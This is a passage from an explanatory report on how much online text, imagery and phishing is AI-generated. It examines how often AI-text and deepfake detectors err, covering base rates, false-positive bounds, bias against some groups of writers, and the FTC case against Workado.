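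The control sample also showed that two detectors' false positives can be independent. Open Pangram and Binoculars both flagged 5,278 of the 1.77 million English and bilingual control pages, close to the 5,422 expected by chance. Open Pangram learned from labelled examples, while Binoculars measures how predictable the words are. Their failures to detect AI text did overlap, however. False positives overlapped far more among the seven detectors that Liang and colleagues tested on essays by non-native speakers.

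Visokay and colleagues measured sensitivity on collections of text already known to be AI-made. The open detector caught 72.5% of fully AI-generated English texts in collections it had not trained on. Including texts related to its training data would have raised that to 89.9% and made the final prevalence estimate about 20% too low. In other languages it caught only 36.3%, and those texts came from models of about 2023.

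The researchers fitted a statistical model with separate false-positive rates for different languages, text lengths and kinds of site, rather than applying the formula once. They estimated that 23.6% of pages in August 2026 had AI-generated or AI-edited text, with a 95% interval from 22.9% to 24.4%. The estimate was 32.8% for English-only pages and 17.0% for pages with no English. It was 29.5% for .com pages and 5.8% for .gov pages.

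That interval is too narrow to cover all the uncertainty. There are no control pages after 2021, so a later rise in flags could come from more AI text or from more false positives on human text. The model lets the detectors' error rates change once, after the control period. Versions that kept this assumption and let prevalence change over time gave estimates between 22.3% and 24.2%, and one that held the error rates fixed gave 27.7%. In a small pilot that let the false-positive rate drift gradually, the estimate fell to between 9% and 22%, depending on how much drift the researchers allowed.

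Two other results are reasons for caution about the exact level. The model estimated a rise of 21.7 points since December 2021, which implies that about 1.9% of pages already contained AI text then, although the true figure should have been close to zero. The second detector, Binoculars, flagged only 8% to 13% of the recent pages that open Pangram flagged, and the model treats it as close to uninformative on web pages, so the estimate rests mainly on one detector. A large rise since 2022 is still hard to dismiss.

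Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, ran the same open detector on 10,000 English-language pages from July 2026 and flagged 10%, less than a third of the estimate for English-only pages a month later. They did not correct for errors, and they used a different cut-off, which flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT. The denominators differ too. Visokay and colleagues calculate that the detector would flag roughly 13% to 19% of English pages if they also counted pages with little or no main text. They say this range brackets the 10%, but 10% falls below it, so part of the gap remains unexplained.

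Bestvater and colleagues flagged 35% of pages published after ChatGPT's release. That is closer to the share a reader of new material would encounter, but according to Pew Research Center, which published the study, only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date, and they are not a random subset. The study's figure for government sites is much less reliable. They flagged 0.76% of .gov pages in early 2026 (five of 669), compared with between 0.2% and 0.4% in 2021 and 2022, so five pages are too few to distinguish AI text from false positives.

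### Admissions essays

*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) is a study of 7,462 applications to a US public policy master's programme. Applicants wrote at least five essays each, and from 2023 the programme explicitly banned generative AI. The researchers ran GPTZero on the essays and counted those it labelled "AI written" with high confidence.

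GPTZero flagged between 0.1% and 0.3% of essays in the control sample, which covered the three application cycles from 2020 to 2022. The 2022 deadline fell one day after ChatGPT's release, so a few of that year's flags may have been correct. By 2025, GPTZero flagged 29% of essays, and 56% of applicants had at least one flagged essay. The 29% figure is the better starting point for a base rate when someone checks a single essay, and the 56% figure is better when someone asks whether an applicant used AI at all.

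GPTZero produced so few false positives that subtracting them hardly changes the result. Nobody knows which applicants used AI, so we can't tell how many AI-written essays GPTZero missed. AI wrote about 33% of the essays in 2025 if GPTZero caught 90% of the AI-written ones, and about 40% if it caught 72.5%.

The measured rate depends even more on how AI use is defined. In 2025, Pangram labeled at least one essay "AI" for 46% of applicants. When the researchers also counted GPTZero's "mixed" label and accepted any level of confidence, the figure was 76%, but that rule had also flagged 5% to 7% of applicants in the control years. GPTZero's stricter rule flagged 69% of international applicants and 39% of domestic ones. Isley and colleagues found no evidence that this gap came from a higher false-positive rate for international applicants.

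Applicants who used AI were also less likely to be admitted, even though the admissions office didn't run detectors. In the 2023 and 2024 cycles, each flagged essay was associated with a chance of admission 7.7 percentage points lower. After the researchers adjusted for about 400 features of the applications, the difference shrank to 1.5 points per essay, or about 3.5 points for the average applicant who used AI. When they also adjusted for essay quality, the difference was 2.6 points per essay.

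The drop from 7.7 to 1.5 means that most of the raw gap reflected other differences between applicants, and differences the researchers could not measure may still affect the adjusted figure. Adjusting for essay quality is also a problem, because AI may have changed the quality. The comparison group also includes people whose AI use GPTZero missed. The estimate for 2023 alone was not statistically significant, and the researchers left out 2025 because the programme had overhauled its admissions process after seeing their results.

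An experiment with five admissions officers supports the idea that readers penalised AI writing. The officers rated earlier applicants' essays for quality and for how likely AI was to have written them. Their suspicions matched GPTZero's labels better than chance (AUC 0.70), and they gave lower quality ratings to essays they suspected. GPTZero's label made no detectable difference to the ratings once the researchers accounted for suspicion and measured quality. An honest applicant whose essay reads like AI could therefore receive the same penalty.

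### Images and video

Counts of AI-made images and video vary widely, partly because researchers look in different places. Kapwing's *The TikTok AI Slop Report* covers the feed of a new account ("AI slop" usually means cheap, mass-produced AI content), and Search Engine Journal reports Kapwing's matching count for YouTube. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) covers top search results in Spain, Germany and Poland. In *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) had experts look for deepfakes (realistic fabricated or manipulated media) among posts found by keyword. In *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election*, Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues (2025) ran a detector on images from three social networks. Science Feedback's *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe* gives only the share of misinformation that is AI-made.

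| Source | What it counted | Denominator | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kapwing | AI slop | First 500 videos shown to a new TikTok account | 59% |
| Search Engine Journal | AI slop | First 500 YouTube Shorts shown to a new account | 21% |
| *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* | Synthetic imagery | Top search results, June 2025 | About 25% on TikTok, 4.9% on Instagram |
| Rijsbosch and colleagues | Deepfakes | 400 posts found with keywords for risks to society | 11% |
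| Livernoche and colleagues | Deepfakes | Election-related images | 5.9% |
| Livernoche and colleagues | Views of harmful deepfakes | All views on X | 0.1% |
| Science Feedback | Posts with AI-generated images or video | Misinformation posts | From 2.6% on Instagram to 24% on TikTok |

None of these figures measures the share of deceptive deepfakes among everything a typical person sees. Kapwing, which sells video software, used a single new account with no viewing history, and its figure includes videos that nobody would mistake for real footage. Search results depend on the keywords used. When Rijsbosch and colleagues searched for AI-related keywords instead, 32 of 100 posts were deepfakes. The Canadian figures come closest to what voters encountered during an election, and most of the deepfakes they include were harmless or unrelated to politics.

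Detector errors also matter when the reported share is as low as 5.9%. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) reports 5.2% false positives and 16.5% false negatives for a general-purpose AI model checked on 340 images, half of them AI-made. These figures and the 78.3% labelled correctly add up to 100%, so they are shares of all 340 images. The model flagged about 18 of the 170 real images, a false-positive rate of about 10%, and missed about a third of the AI-made ones. A tool with that false-positive rate would flag more than 5.9% of a collection with no AI images. Livernoche and colleagues used a different detector, which they describe as highly accurate, but the reliability of a prevalence this low depends on the detector's false-positive rate on the same kind of images.

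### Phishing among delivered messages

A phishing warning in someone's inbox applies to messages that have been delivered. Email providers and phone networks block many scams before delivery, so the share of scams among messages sent overstates the base rate among delivered messages. Complaints to the police or a bank leave out harmless messages, so they can't be used to calculate a base rate either.

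The measured share of phishing emails can depend heavily on whether the denominator is all emails sent or only those delivered. Suppose 5% of the emails sent to a provider's customers are phishing, and the provider's filter stops 99% of those while letting every real message through. Then only about 0.05% of delivered emails are phishing.

Correcting for false positives is of little use for a number that small. A tool with 90% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate would flag 1.04% of the delivered messages, compared with 1.00% if none of them were phishing. An evaluator would need to know the false-positive rate to within a few hundredths of a percentage point to tell these apart.

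Checking the flagged messages by hand works better, because an expert can inspect the link or ask the supposed sender. The prevalence is then

π = flag rate × share of flags that are correct / sensitivity

If a tool flags 1,044 of 100,000 delivered messages and experts confirm that 45 of these are phishing, a sensitivity of 90% (the share of phishing messages the tool catches) implies 50 phishing messages in total, a base rate of 0.05%. The sensitivity is hard to verify, because the five missed messages are among the nearly 99,000 that the tool did not flag. Evaluators of AI text usually can't use this method, because reading an essay seldom establishes who wrote it.

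### The same tool at very different base rates

GPTZero flagged 29% of the admissions essays from 2025 and 0.1% of those from 2020, a rate nearly 300 times as high. The true ratio between the base rates was probably even larger, since the flags from 2020 were almost certainly false. Anyone who runs today's detector on a mixture of old and new documents is therefore testing groups with very different base rates.

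For images and video, the base rate also depends on what the user is worried about. AI slop made up 59% of the new TikTok feed, while harmful deepfakes drew 0.1% of views on X. If a tool with 90% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate flagged a video in that TikTok feed as AI-made, it would be right about 99% of the time. For someone on X who cares only about harmful deepfakes, at most about 8% of the tool's flags would be useful, and fewer in practice because it would also flag harmless AI images.

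The base rate for a scam checker can vary even more. People may paste in only messages they already doubt, and if half of those are scams, the base rate is 1,000 times that of the inbox in the invented example. With the same error rates, 99% of the checker's flags on pasted messages would be correct, compared with 4% if it scanned the whole inbox.

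## How often AI-text detectors are wrong

The examples so far have mostly assumed false-positive rates of 1% or 5%. In recent tests on ordinary English prose, the best commercial AI-text detectors had lower rates, while some free ones flagged almost every human-written text. The gap comes partly from how the detectors work and partly from their thresholds for flagging text.

### Likelihood tests

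A likelihood test needs no examples of AI writing. A language model reads the text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the software records how probable the model considered each token that actually came next. Averaging the surprise over all N tokens gives the log-perplexity:

log PPL = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token | the tokens before it)

The simplest detectors flag any text whose log-perplexity is low enough. They miss AI-written text when someone asks a chatbot for something odd. *VietBinoculars* (2025), which adapts a later method to Vietnamese, gives the example of a request for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. Few texts use those two words together, so the chatbot's answer has high perplexity and the detector classifies it as human-written.

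That later method is Binoculars, from *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (2024). It adds a second language model, which reads the same text and makes its own predictions at each position. The software works out how surprising one model's predictions are to the other, a quantity called cross-perplexity, and uses it as a yardstick:

score = log PPL / log cross-PPL

An unusual topic raises both log-perplexity and log cross-perplexity, so dividing the first by the second cancels much of the topic's effect. In an invented example, the capybara passage has a log-perplexity of 2.4 and a log cross-perplexity of 3.0, while a person's account of a train journey scores 2.2 on both. Perplexity alone makes the person's text look more machine-like. The ratio is 0.8 for the capybara passage and 1.0 for the train journey, which correctly ranks the capybara passage as more machine-like. *The Rise of AI-Generated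 Content in Wikipedia* (2024) explains that the user then flags scores below a threshold that gives the false-positive rate they want.

Likelihood tests also tend to flag predictable human writing, a problem that the ratio reduces but doesn't remove.

### Trained classifiers

To build a classifier, developers collect human-written texts, have language models write counterparts, and train a neural network to give the AI texts higher scores. They then set a threshold using human texts that were kept out of training. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) describes the common practice of setting the threshold at the 99th percentile of human texts' scores to get a false-positive rate of 1%.

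Developers can reduce false positives further through hard-negative mining. They run the trained detector over a large pool of human writing, add the texts it wrongly flags to the training set, and train again. According to the research group Epoch AI, Pangram reports that repeating this process pushes its false-positive rate towards zero.

A classifier tends to flag human text that is unlike its human training examples, or that shares some accidental feature with its AI examples. Ozaman (2026), in *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?*, trained one on Kazakh text. It ranked AI text above human text almost perfectly (AUC 0.998), but at its default threshold it flagged 7.6% of human passages, and 24.4% when they were cut to their first 50 words. Part of the reason seems to be that the classifier learned to treat short length as a sign of AI, because 18.5% of the AI texts had fewer than 120 words,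 compared with 0.5% of the human ones. Hard-negative mining can correct this only if the pool of human texts it searches includes short ones.

A badly chosen threshold can make a usable detection score useless. *Who Writes What* (2025) reproduces a test of free detectors at untuned thresholds. One of them, GLTR, looks at how highly a language model ranks each word. It flagged 99.3% of human texts at a threshold of 0.5, which someone who downloads the tool might leave unchanged, and 0.05% at 0.95.

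### Tests of the commercial detectors

In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) collected 1,992 human-written passages from before 2020. About half were excerpts from novels, and the rest were news articles, blog posts, résumés, and product and restaurant reviews. Four language models each wrote a counterpart to every passage, for a total of 7,968 AI texts. The researchers tested Pangram, GPTZero, Originality.ai and a free classifier trained on the output of GPT-2, a language model from 2019.

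Epoch AI tested newer versions of the three commercial detectors in June 2026. Its human sample was 495 passages of about 500 words by 99 established authors, all from before 2022 and split evenly between blogs, fiction and scientific writing. Three recent models wrote the AI texts. For the harder texts, Epoch AI showed the model five passages by one of the authors and asked for a new piece in the same style. For the easier ones, it gave only a short prompt, such as a request for a short story about a lost dog.

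In the table, the Jabarian and Imas results use a threshold of 0.5, and the Epoch AI results use each detector's own verdict. Ranges cover the four models that wrote the AI texts.

| Detector | False positives, Jabarian and Imas | Misses, Jabarian and Imas | False positives, Epoch AI | Misses, short prompt | Misses, imitated style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 1.3–2.7% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
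| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3–2.9% | 0% | 0.7% | 11% |
| Originality.ai | 0.1% | 2.7–37% | 3.8% (19 texts) | 0.3% | 18% |
| Free GPT-2 classifier | 95% | 0.5–1.8% | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

The free classifier missed very little AI text because it flagged nearly everything. Originality.ai flagged 0.1% of human texts in the first test but 3.8% in the second, which shows how poorly one test can predict another. Of its 19 errors in the second test, 16 were on fiction, although fiction made up half of the first sample too. Between the tests, the detector's version changed, and the fiction changed from novels published before 2000 to short stories by more recent authors.

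Jabarian and Imas also report results at "optimised" thresholds, which maximise sensitivity minus the false-positive rate. Those results overstate the detectors' accuracy because the researchers chose a separate threshold for each genre using the same texts they then used to count errors. Originality.ai's threshold was 0.003 for novels and 0.72 for résumés. At a threshold of 0.5, it missed 37% of the texts by Claude Opus 4, but at the tuned thresholds it missed under 5% in every genre. An instructor couldn't tune a detector this way without already knowing which essays AI wrote.

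Detectors have more trouble with short texts. On passages of under 50 words, again with tuned thresholds, Pangram flagged 1.9% of human-written Amazon reviews and 2.5% of restaurant reviews, and GPTZero flagged about 3% of each. There were only 160 human passages this short, so each percentage reflects only a handful of flagged texts. Originality.ai refused to score some of the passages, which may be the best way to handle texts this short.

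Jabarian and Imas then ran the AI texts through StealthGPT, a "humanizer", which is a program that rewrites AI text to evade detectors. Pangram still caught nearly all the longer texts. Originality.ai missed up to 21% of the shorter ones, and GPTZero missed about half or more in most genres. But a detector that withstands one humanizer can fail against another. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on AI-written and AI-revised research abstracts. Pangram at first missed between 13% and 19% of them. After the abstracts went through a different humanizer, Undetectable AI, both Pangram and GPTZero missed at least 96%.

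The imitation results may matter more for schools, because imitation requires no special software. A student can paste five old essays into a chatbot and ask for a sixth. The detectors had the most trouble with scientific writing, where each missed between 24% and 29% of the imitations. Pangram missed 16 of the 33 scientific imitations written by Gemini 3.1 Pro. If a detector misses 25% of AI texts, a clean result reduces the odds that AI wrote the text only to about a quarter of what they were before the test.

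### GPTZero's objection

GPTZero objected that Jabarian and Imas had used the wrong field of its output. They used the average of the sentence scores, which the company says isn't suitable for classifying a whole document, instead of the document label. When the company reran the test with the document label, false positives fell from about 14 to one, and the number of AI texts missed fell from about 109 to 52 out of 7,968.

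The complaint about the field is fair, since an average over sentences and a verdict on a document measure different things. But the new run also used a version of the detector from December 2025, after the study came out, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from using a different field and how much came from the update.

The company's main claim is that GPTZero was more accurate than Pangram, at 99.5% against 99.1%. It says Pangram's labels were the ones in use when the researchers collected their data, so the comparison may be between a new GPTZero and an old Pangram. Both made one false positive. The re-run does show that a recent GPTZero rarely flags human text of these kinds, which agrees with Epoch AI's result.

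### What zero errors prove

Zero errors in a test don't mean an error rate of zero. If a detector's true false-positive rate is f, the chance that it flags none of n independent human texts is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that the test leaves reasonably open:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Human texts, none flagged | Highest plausible false-positive rate |
|---|---|
| 99 | 3.0% |
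| 495 | 0.6% |
| 1,992 | 0.15% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Epoch AI's results on 495 passages are consistent with a false-positive rate as high as about 0.6%, or one in 165. Confirming a rate of one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 human-written texts with no flags, or about 47,000 with one. The difference matters when AI text is rare. If 1% of texts are AI-written and a detector catches 90% of them, a flag is right 60% of the time at a false-positive rate of 0.6%, and 99% of the time at 0.01%.

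The formula also assumes that the texts are independent, but Epoch AI took five from each of 99 authors. If a detector's errors depend on the writer's style, the sample is closer to 99 independent observations than to 495, and up to 3% of similar writers could be prone to false flags even though none appeared in the sample.

When Jabarian and Imas cap the false-positive rate at 0.01%, Pangram still misses only about 1% of AI texts. But one false positive among 1,992 texts is already a rate of 0.05%, so meeting the cap just means that Pangram made no false positives in this sample. This sample is also too small to show that Pangram would make only one in 10,000.

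Even if a detector raised no false alarms on 30,000 novels, that would not show how often it wrongly flags lab reports. The open version of Pangram, for example, did much worse on old web pages than on its benchmark.

### Second-language writers

The best-known evidence that detectors are unfair is still the 61.3% false-positive rate that Liang and colleagues found in 2023. The detectors they tested are now outdated, and later results are mixed.

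Park, Jeong and Kim (*Style as a Confound*, 2026) had access to 135,389 academic documents that non-native speakers had sent to a professional editing service, each paired with a native-speaking editor's revision. One of the researchers works for the service. The team ran 13 free detectors on both versions and counted every flag on a document from 2018 to 2022 as a false positive. The table shows six of the 13 detectors.

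| Detector | Method | Originals flagged | Edited versions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-rank | Word probability | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | Likelihood comparison | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| Binoculars | Likelihood ratio | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| RoBERTa | Trained classifier | 93.1% | 93.9% |
| RADAR | Trained classifier | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| MAGE | Trained classifier | 16.7% | 7.6% |

The researchers left every detector at its standard settings, so the 100% probably reflects a bad threshold more than anything about second-language writing. The comparison between versions is more informative because the author and content stay the same. If detectors were reacting to non-native phrasing, a native speaker's corrections should have reduced the flags. They reduced them for MAGE but increased them for Fast-DetectGPT. Detectors therefore respond to style differently. They don't all penalise non-native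 English, and polishing one's English doesn't reliably prevent a flag.

Park and colleagues didn't test any commercial tools. The best evidence on those comes from Isley and colleagues, who found no sign that GPTZero had a higher false-positive rate among international applicants or among people who had taken an English-language test such as TOEFL or IELTS. GPTZero made so few errors on the older essays that they could have missed a modest difference between the groups, but not one as large as the 2023 result. Ozaman also cites a replication in Czech that found no systematic bias.

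### Kazakh text

Detectors do much worse in a language they weren't built for. Ozaman collected 3,811 Kazakh passages that predate ChatGPT and tested five widely downloaded detectors, all trained on English. One of them, TMR, flagged 81.4% of the human passages in the test set and on average gave human text higher scores than AI text. Another, Desklib, flagged 79.6% of student reports and essays. A third flagged no text, human or AI. Ozaman calculates that if AI wrote 5% of submissions, 97% of those TMR flagged would be human-written.

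Changing the thresholds didn't help. When Ozaman set the five detectors to flag 1% of human text, none caught more than 1.3% of AI text, so their scores barely distinguished AI from human text in Kazakh. Only 33 of the 52 human passages checked were valid, but TMR still flagged 28 of those 33 as AI.

GPTZero, Pangram and Originality.ai don't list Kazakh as a supported language, and Turnitin returns no report for it. Returning no report leaves some Kazakh writing unchecked, but it is better than returning an unreliable score. The free detectors return a confident score for any text and don't warn instructors that the score is meaningless for Kazakh.

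### Autistic writers

Some autistic people have reported that detectors mistake their writing for AI. In *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, Chambers and Kelley (2026) tested a detector on 59,947 Reddit posts. It flagged 1.9% of posts from forums for autistic people and 1.5% of posts from general forums. When they cut posts to exactly 300 words, so that length couldn't explain the gap, the figures were 1.7% and 1.2%. After they adjusted for other features of the text, the odds of a flag were about 50% higher for the autism forums.

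This is weak evidence about today's tools. OpenAI released the detector in 2019 to recognise GPT-2. Posting in an autism forum is also an imperfect stand-in for a diagnosis, since relatives post there too and autistic people also post elsewhere. Some posts date from as late as 2024, so a few flags may have been correct. If the gap is real, it is about one extra false flag per 200 posts, far smaller than the differences between detectors.

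### Garland's argument

Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, argues that false accusations are unavoidable however good the detector is. Earlier theory compared AI text with a single distribution of human writing, but an instructor has many students with different writing styles and doesn't know each student's style. If some of them write much as AI does, a detector that catches AI text must flag their writing too.

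The mathematics uses the total variation distance from the first section. No detector's flag rate can differ between two sources by more than the distance between them. So if a detector catches a share β of AI texts, and a student's writing lies at distance δ from AI text, it must flag that student's honest work at least β − δ of the time. If a share s of students lies within that distance, then across all students

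average false-positive rate ≥ s × (β − δ)

In Garland's example, the writing of 10% of students is within a distance of 0.05 of AI text, and the detector catches 80% of AI text. The detector must then wrongly flag at least 75% of these students' essays, so the overall false-positive rate is at least 7.5%. That would mean about 750 false accusations at a university that checks one essay from each of 10,000 students. If the student whose writing is closest to AI text is at a distance of 0.05, and the university limits every student's false-positive rate to 1%, the detector can catch at most 6% of AI text.

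The inequality is correct, but Garland says plainly that the 10% and the 0.05 are illustrative and that nobody has measured them. The test results above make it possible to check them, by turning the formula around:

s ≤ false-positive rate / (β − δ)

In Epoch AI's test, GPTZero caught 99% of the AI texts generated from short prompts, with a false-positive rate of at most about 0.6%. This means no more than 0.6% of the human writing can have been within δ = 0.05 of AI text. Established authors may be unusually distinctive, so the admissions essays are a better check. GPTZero flagged at most 0.3% of the essays written before ChatGPT, many of them by international applicants. Even if it catches only half of AI-written essays, at most 0.7% of the applicants' writing was within 0.05 of AI text.

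Garland defends the higher figure partly by citing the 61.3% that Liang and colleagues found. But as Garland warns later in the paper, a detector's failure to tell two kinds of text apart doesn't prove that they are similar, because the detector may be poor.

When AI imitates a particular writer, its text becomes more like that person's, so a detector must either miss more AI text or falsely flag more human text. In Epoch AI's test, the miss rate rose to between 10% and 18%, while the false positive rate stayed the same because the thresholds did not change. Varied student writing therefore forces a choice between false accusations and misses, and companies that keep false positives near zero have mostly chosen misses.

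The second result is also harder to dismiss than the first. A detector with an average false-positive rate of 0.1% could still flag every essay by one student in 1,000, and none of these tests could identify that student. Garland adds that human and AI writing are more alike on tightly constrained tasks, such as a 500-word summary of a set article. Tests on novels and blogs provide little evidence of how detectors perform on such tasks.

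### Polished text and "mixed" verdicts

The near-zero rates apply to text that AI never touched, and they rise steeply once someone asks a chatbot to tidy up a draft. *Almost AI, Almost Human* (2025) reports that after Llama 2 7B made "extremely minor" edits to human-written texts, GPTZero flagged 65% of them, Pangram 43% and ZeroGPT 32%. Those figures come from early 2025 and may be high. The paper gives results for several editing models with another detector, GLTR, which flagged more texts after edits by Llama 2 7B, a small, old model, than after edits by the others. *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (Almohaimeed, Almohaimeed and colleagues, 2025) reports an even sharper change in Originality.ai's results, from 8% of untouched Arabic articles flagged to 88% after either of two language models had polished them at a nominal 10%.

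Whether those flags are errors depends on what "AI-written" means. Karr and colleagues asked a chatbot to improve 306 abstracts published between 2013 and 2015. Neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any of the originals, but Pangram flagged 64% of the improved versions and GPTZero flagged 38%. The researchers describe Pangram's result both as a 64% risk of falsely accusing people who used AI to help with their own work and as a 36% miss rate for AI-produced text. They had asked the chatbot for better prose that sounded more human, which goes beyond correcting grammar, so an instructor who allows only grammar checks might consider most of the flags correct.

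Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026) set out competing definitions of AI-written text in *'Your AI Text is not Mine'*. The usual definition labels a whole document as AI-written if AI supplied at least a certain share of its words, but researchers often don't state that cut-off. If AI supplied 30% of an essay's words, a flag is correct with a 20% cut-off and a false positive with a 50% cut-off. Other definitions judge each sentence separately, or count a sentence only if the request that produced it broke the rules, so that "fix my commas" is acceptable but "write my conclusion" isn't. A detector that has only the finished text can't check the request.

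Some detectors return a third verdict, "mixed", and researchers count it in different ways.

| Source | "Mixed" on a human text | "Mixed" on an AI text |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | False positive | Miss |
| GPTZero's re-run | False positive | Correct |
| *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* | False positive | Correct |
| Isley and colleagues, main analysis | Not counted as a flag | Not counted as a flag |

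Counting "mixed" verdicts as detections can noticeably change the measured error rates. If Epoch AI had done so, Pangram's miss rate on imitated styles would have fallen from 10.1% to 6.1%, and GPTZero's from 10.8% to 8.8%. False positives would have stayed at zero, because neither detector called any of the human passages mixed. But in Isley and colleagues' study, counting "mixed" verdicts raised false positives.

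*Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) shows that what counts as a detector error depends on a conference's rules. Pangram labelled 74.7% of AI-polished human reviews "human", and GPTZero labelled 10.5% of them that way. These labels are misses if the conference bans AI, which makes GPTZero much the better tool, but they are correct if it allows polishing, which makes Pangram better. Even when "mixed" labels are treated as human under rules that allow polishing, the paper finds that the detectors would flag an unacceptable share of reviews that followed the rules.

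Pangram was more lenient than GPTZero on these reviews but stricter on Karr's abstracts. A school that permits some AI help can't infer its false-positive rate from either result. It would have to apply the kind of help it allows to human drafts, run them through the detector, and count how many are flagged.

### Advertised accuracy

Companies often advertise accuracy, the share of all test texts that a detector labels correctly. This figure combines missed AI texts with false alarms, so it can hide the false alarms, which matter more. In a test with equal numbers of human and AI texts, a detector with 98% accuracy might miss 4% of the AI texts and never flag a human one, or it might catch every AI text and flag 4% of the human ones. At a base rate of 1% AI text, every flag from the first detector would be right, but only about 20% of the flags from the second would be.

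Advertised accuracy may also come from tests on a different kind of text than customers need to check. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought a case against Workado, which sold an "AI Content Detector" mainly to marketers and other writers. Workado advertised 98.3% accuracy and said the detector was trained on blog posts, Wikipedia entries and essays. According to the complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, the company used a free model that students in Norway had built for an undergraduate thesis. The students had trained it only on research abstracts, half of them written by ChatGPT, and the 98.3% came from their tests on academic text. On non-academic text, their best accuracy was 74.5%, and the model caught 53.2% of the AI-generated texts.

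The FTC then confused sensitivity with accuracy in an April 2025 press release. It gave the accuracy on general-purpose content as 53% and quoted an official who said the product "did no better than a coin toss", but 53.2% is the share of AI texts the model caught. If that figure comes from the same test as the 74.5% accuracy figure, and the test had equal numbers of human and AI texts, the model wrongly flagged only about 4% of the human ones. A flag would then multiply the odds that AI wrote a text by about 13, whereas a coin toss would leave them unchanged. Workado's claim was still far from what the tests supported, and the model would have missed nearly half of the AI text.

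The FTC gave the settlement final approval in August 2025. The order binds only Workado, which may not make claims about how well its detectors work unless it has competent and reliable evidence at the time. According to the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025), the order also covers image and video tools, and Workado must describe its evidence on any web page about a covered product within a day of making such a claim.

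## How often deepfake detectors are wrong

Deepfake detectors have done worse in independent tests than the best commercial text detectors, and the deepfake tests contain far fewer genuine items. In a test published in July 2026, five commercial tools missed between 1% and 75% of fake images. It included only 21 real images, too few to tell a false-positive rate of 1% from one of 10%.

### What the detectors measure

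Image generators leave traces that cameras don't. Many generators work on a compressed version of a picture and then enlarge it, which leaves regular patterns in the fine detail. *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) describes detectors that search for these patterns in an image's frequency spectrum, which separates coarse detail from fine. Other detectors pass the picture through a diffusion model, the kind of generator behind many text-to-image tools, and check how closely the model can reproduce it. The model usually reproduces generated pictures more closely than photographs.

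Face swaps need a different approach because most of the picture is genuine. *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild* (Pirogov and Artemev, 2025) describes a detector called SBI, whose developers trained it without actual deepfakes, using blends of two altered copies of the same photograph. From these it learns to recognise the edge of a pasted region, mismatched colours and misaligned facial features.

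Some companies combine several models. Miyachi and Uys (2026), in *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, describe the image detector sold by their company, BitMind. It shrinks or crops the image to 384 by 384 pixels, runs it through four large vision models, and converts a weighted average of their outputs to a score between 0 and 1. The four models fail on different material. On one set of face swaps, one did much worse than guessing, with an AUC of 0.21, while two others scored about 0.95.

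Video detectors usually score a sample of frames and combine the results, and some also analyse motion. How they combine the scores affects the false-positive rate. In *Fit for Purpose?*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025) took ten frames from each video for the detectors that could only read still images, and averaged only the scores above 0.5, if there were any, so one flagged frame was enough to flag the whole video. If each frame of a real video had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, this rule would flag 40% of real videos. The true figure would be lower because frames from the same clip look alike.

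Voice detectors learn similar differences from the raw sound wave or its frequency spectrum. For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) cut recordings into four-second pieces because some open voice detectors accept nothing longer. The detectors were 35 percentage points less accurate on pieces that contained no speech, even after retraining on similar recordings.

### Why the scores shift

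Social networks compress and shrink most of what people upload, and compression discards fine detail, which contains many of the traces of a deepfake. Pirogov and Artemev, who work for the identity-verification company Sumsub, tested six open detectors on more than 500,000 face-swapped images. Fewer than half of the detectors had an AUC above 0.60. The researchers also altered the images as fraudsters do, by shrinking them to 128 pixels, compressing them as JPEG files, or running them through a program that sharpens faces.

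Miyachi and Uys later tested BitMind's detector with the same alterations and compared its results with the earlier ones. The table gives the AUC for four of the detectors.

| Detector | Original | Shrunk | Compressed | Face sharpened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBI | 0.86 | 0.36 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| CADDM | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| MAT | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| BitMind | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.996 |

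When images were shrunk, SBI more often than not scored real ones as more likely to be fake than actual fakes. MAT did better on compressed images than on originals. A user who checks a screenshot of a reposted picture can't correct for the lost quality just by trusting the score less, because quality loss can make a score less or more accurate, depending on the detector.

Altering images can also shift a detector's scores without changing their ranking. On the original and sharpened images together, BitMind's detector had an AUC of 0.95 but labelled only 68% correctly at its default threshold, mostly because it missed fakes.

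Small edits cause the same problem. If someone uses AI to replace one object in a photograph, most of the picture is still genuine, so the overall score stays low. BitMind's detector caught only 41% of the images edited with a tool called LaMa, although its AUC on them was 0.98. Finding a better threshold for such edits would take a large collection of labelled images, which a person checking one photograph doesn't have.

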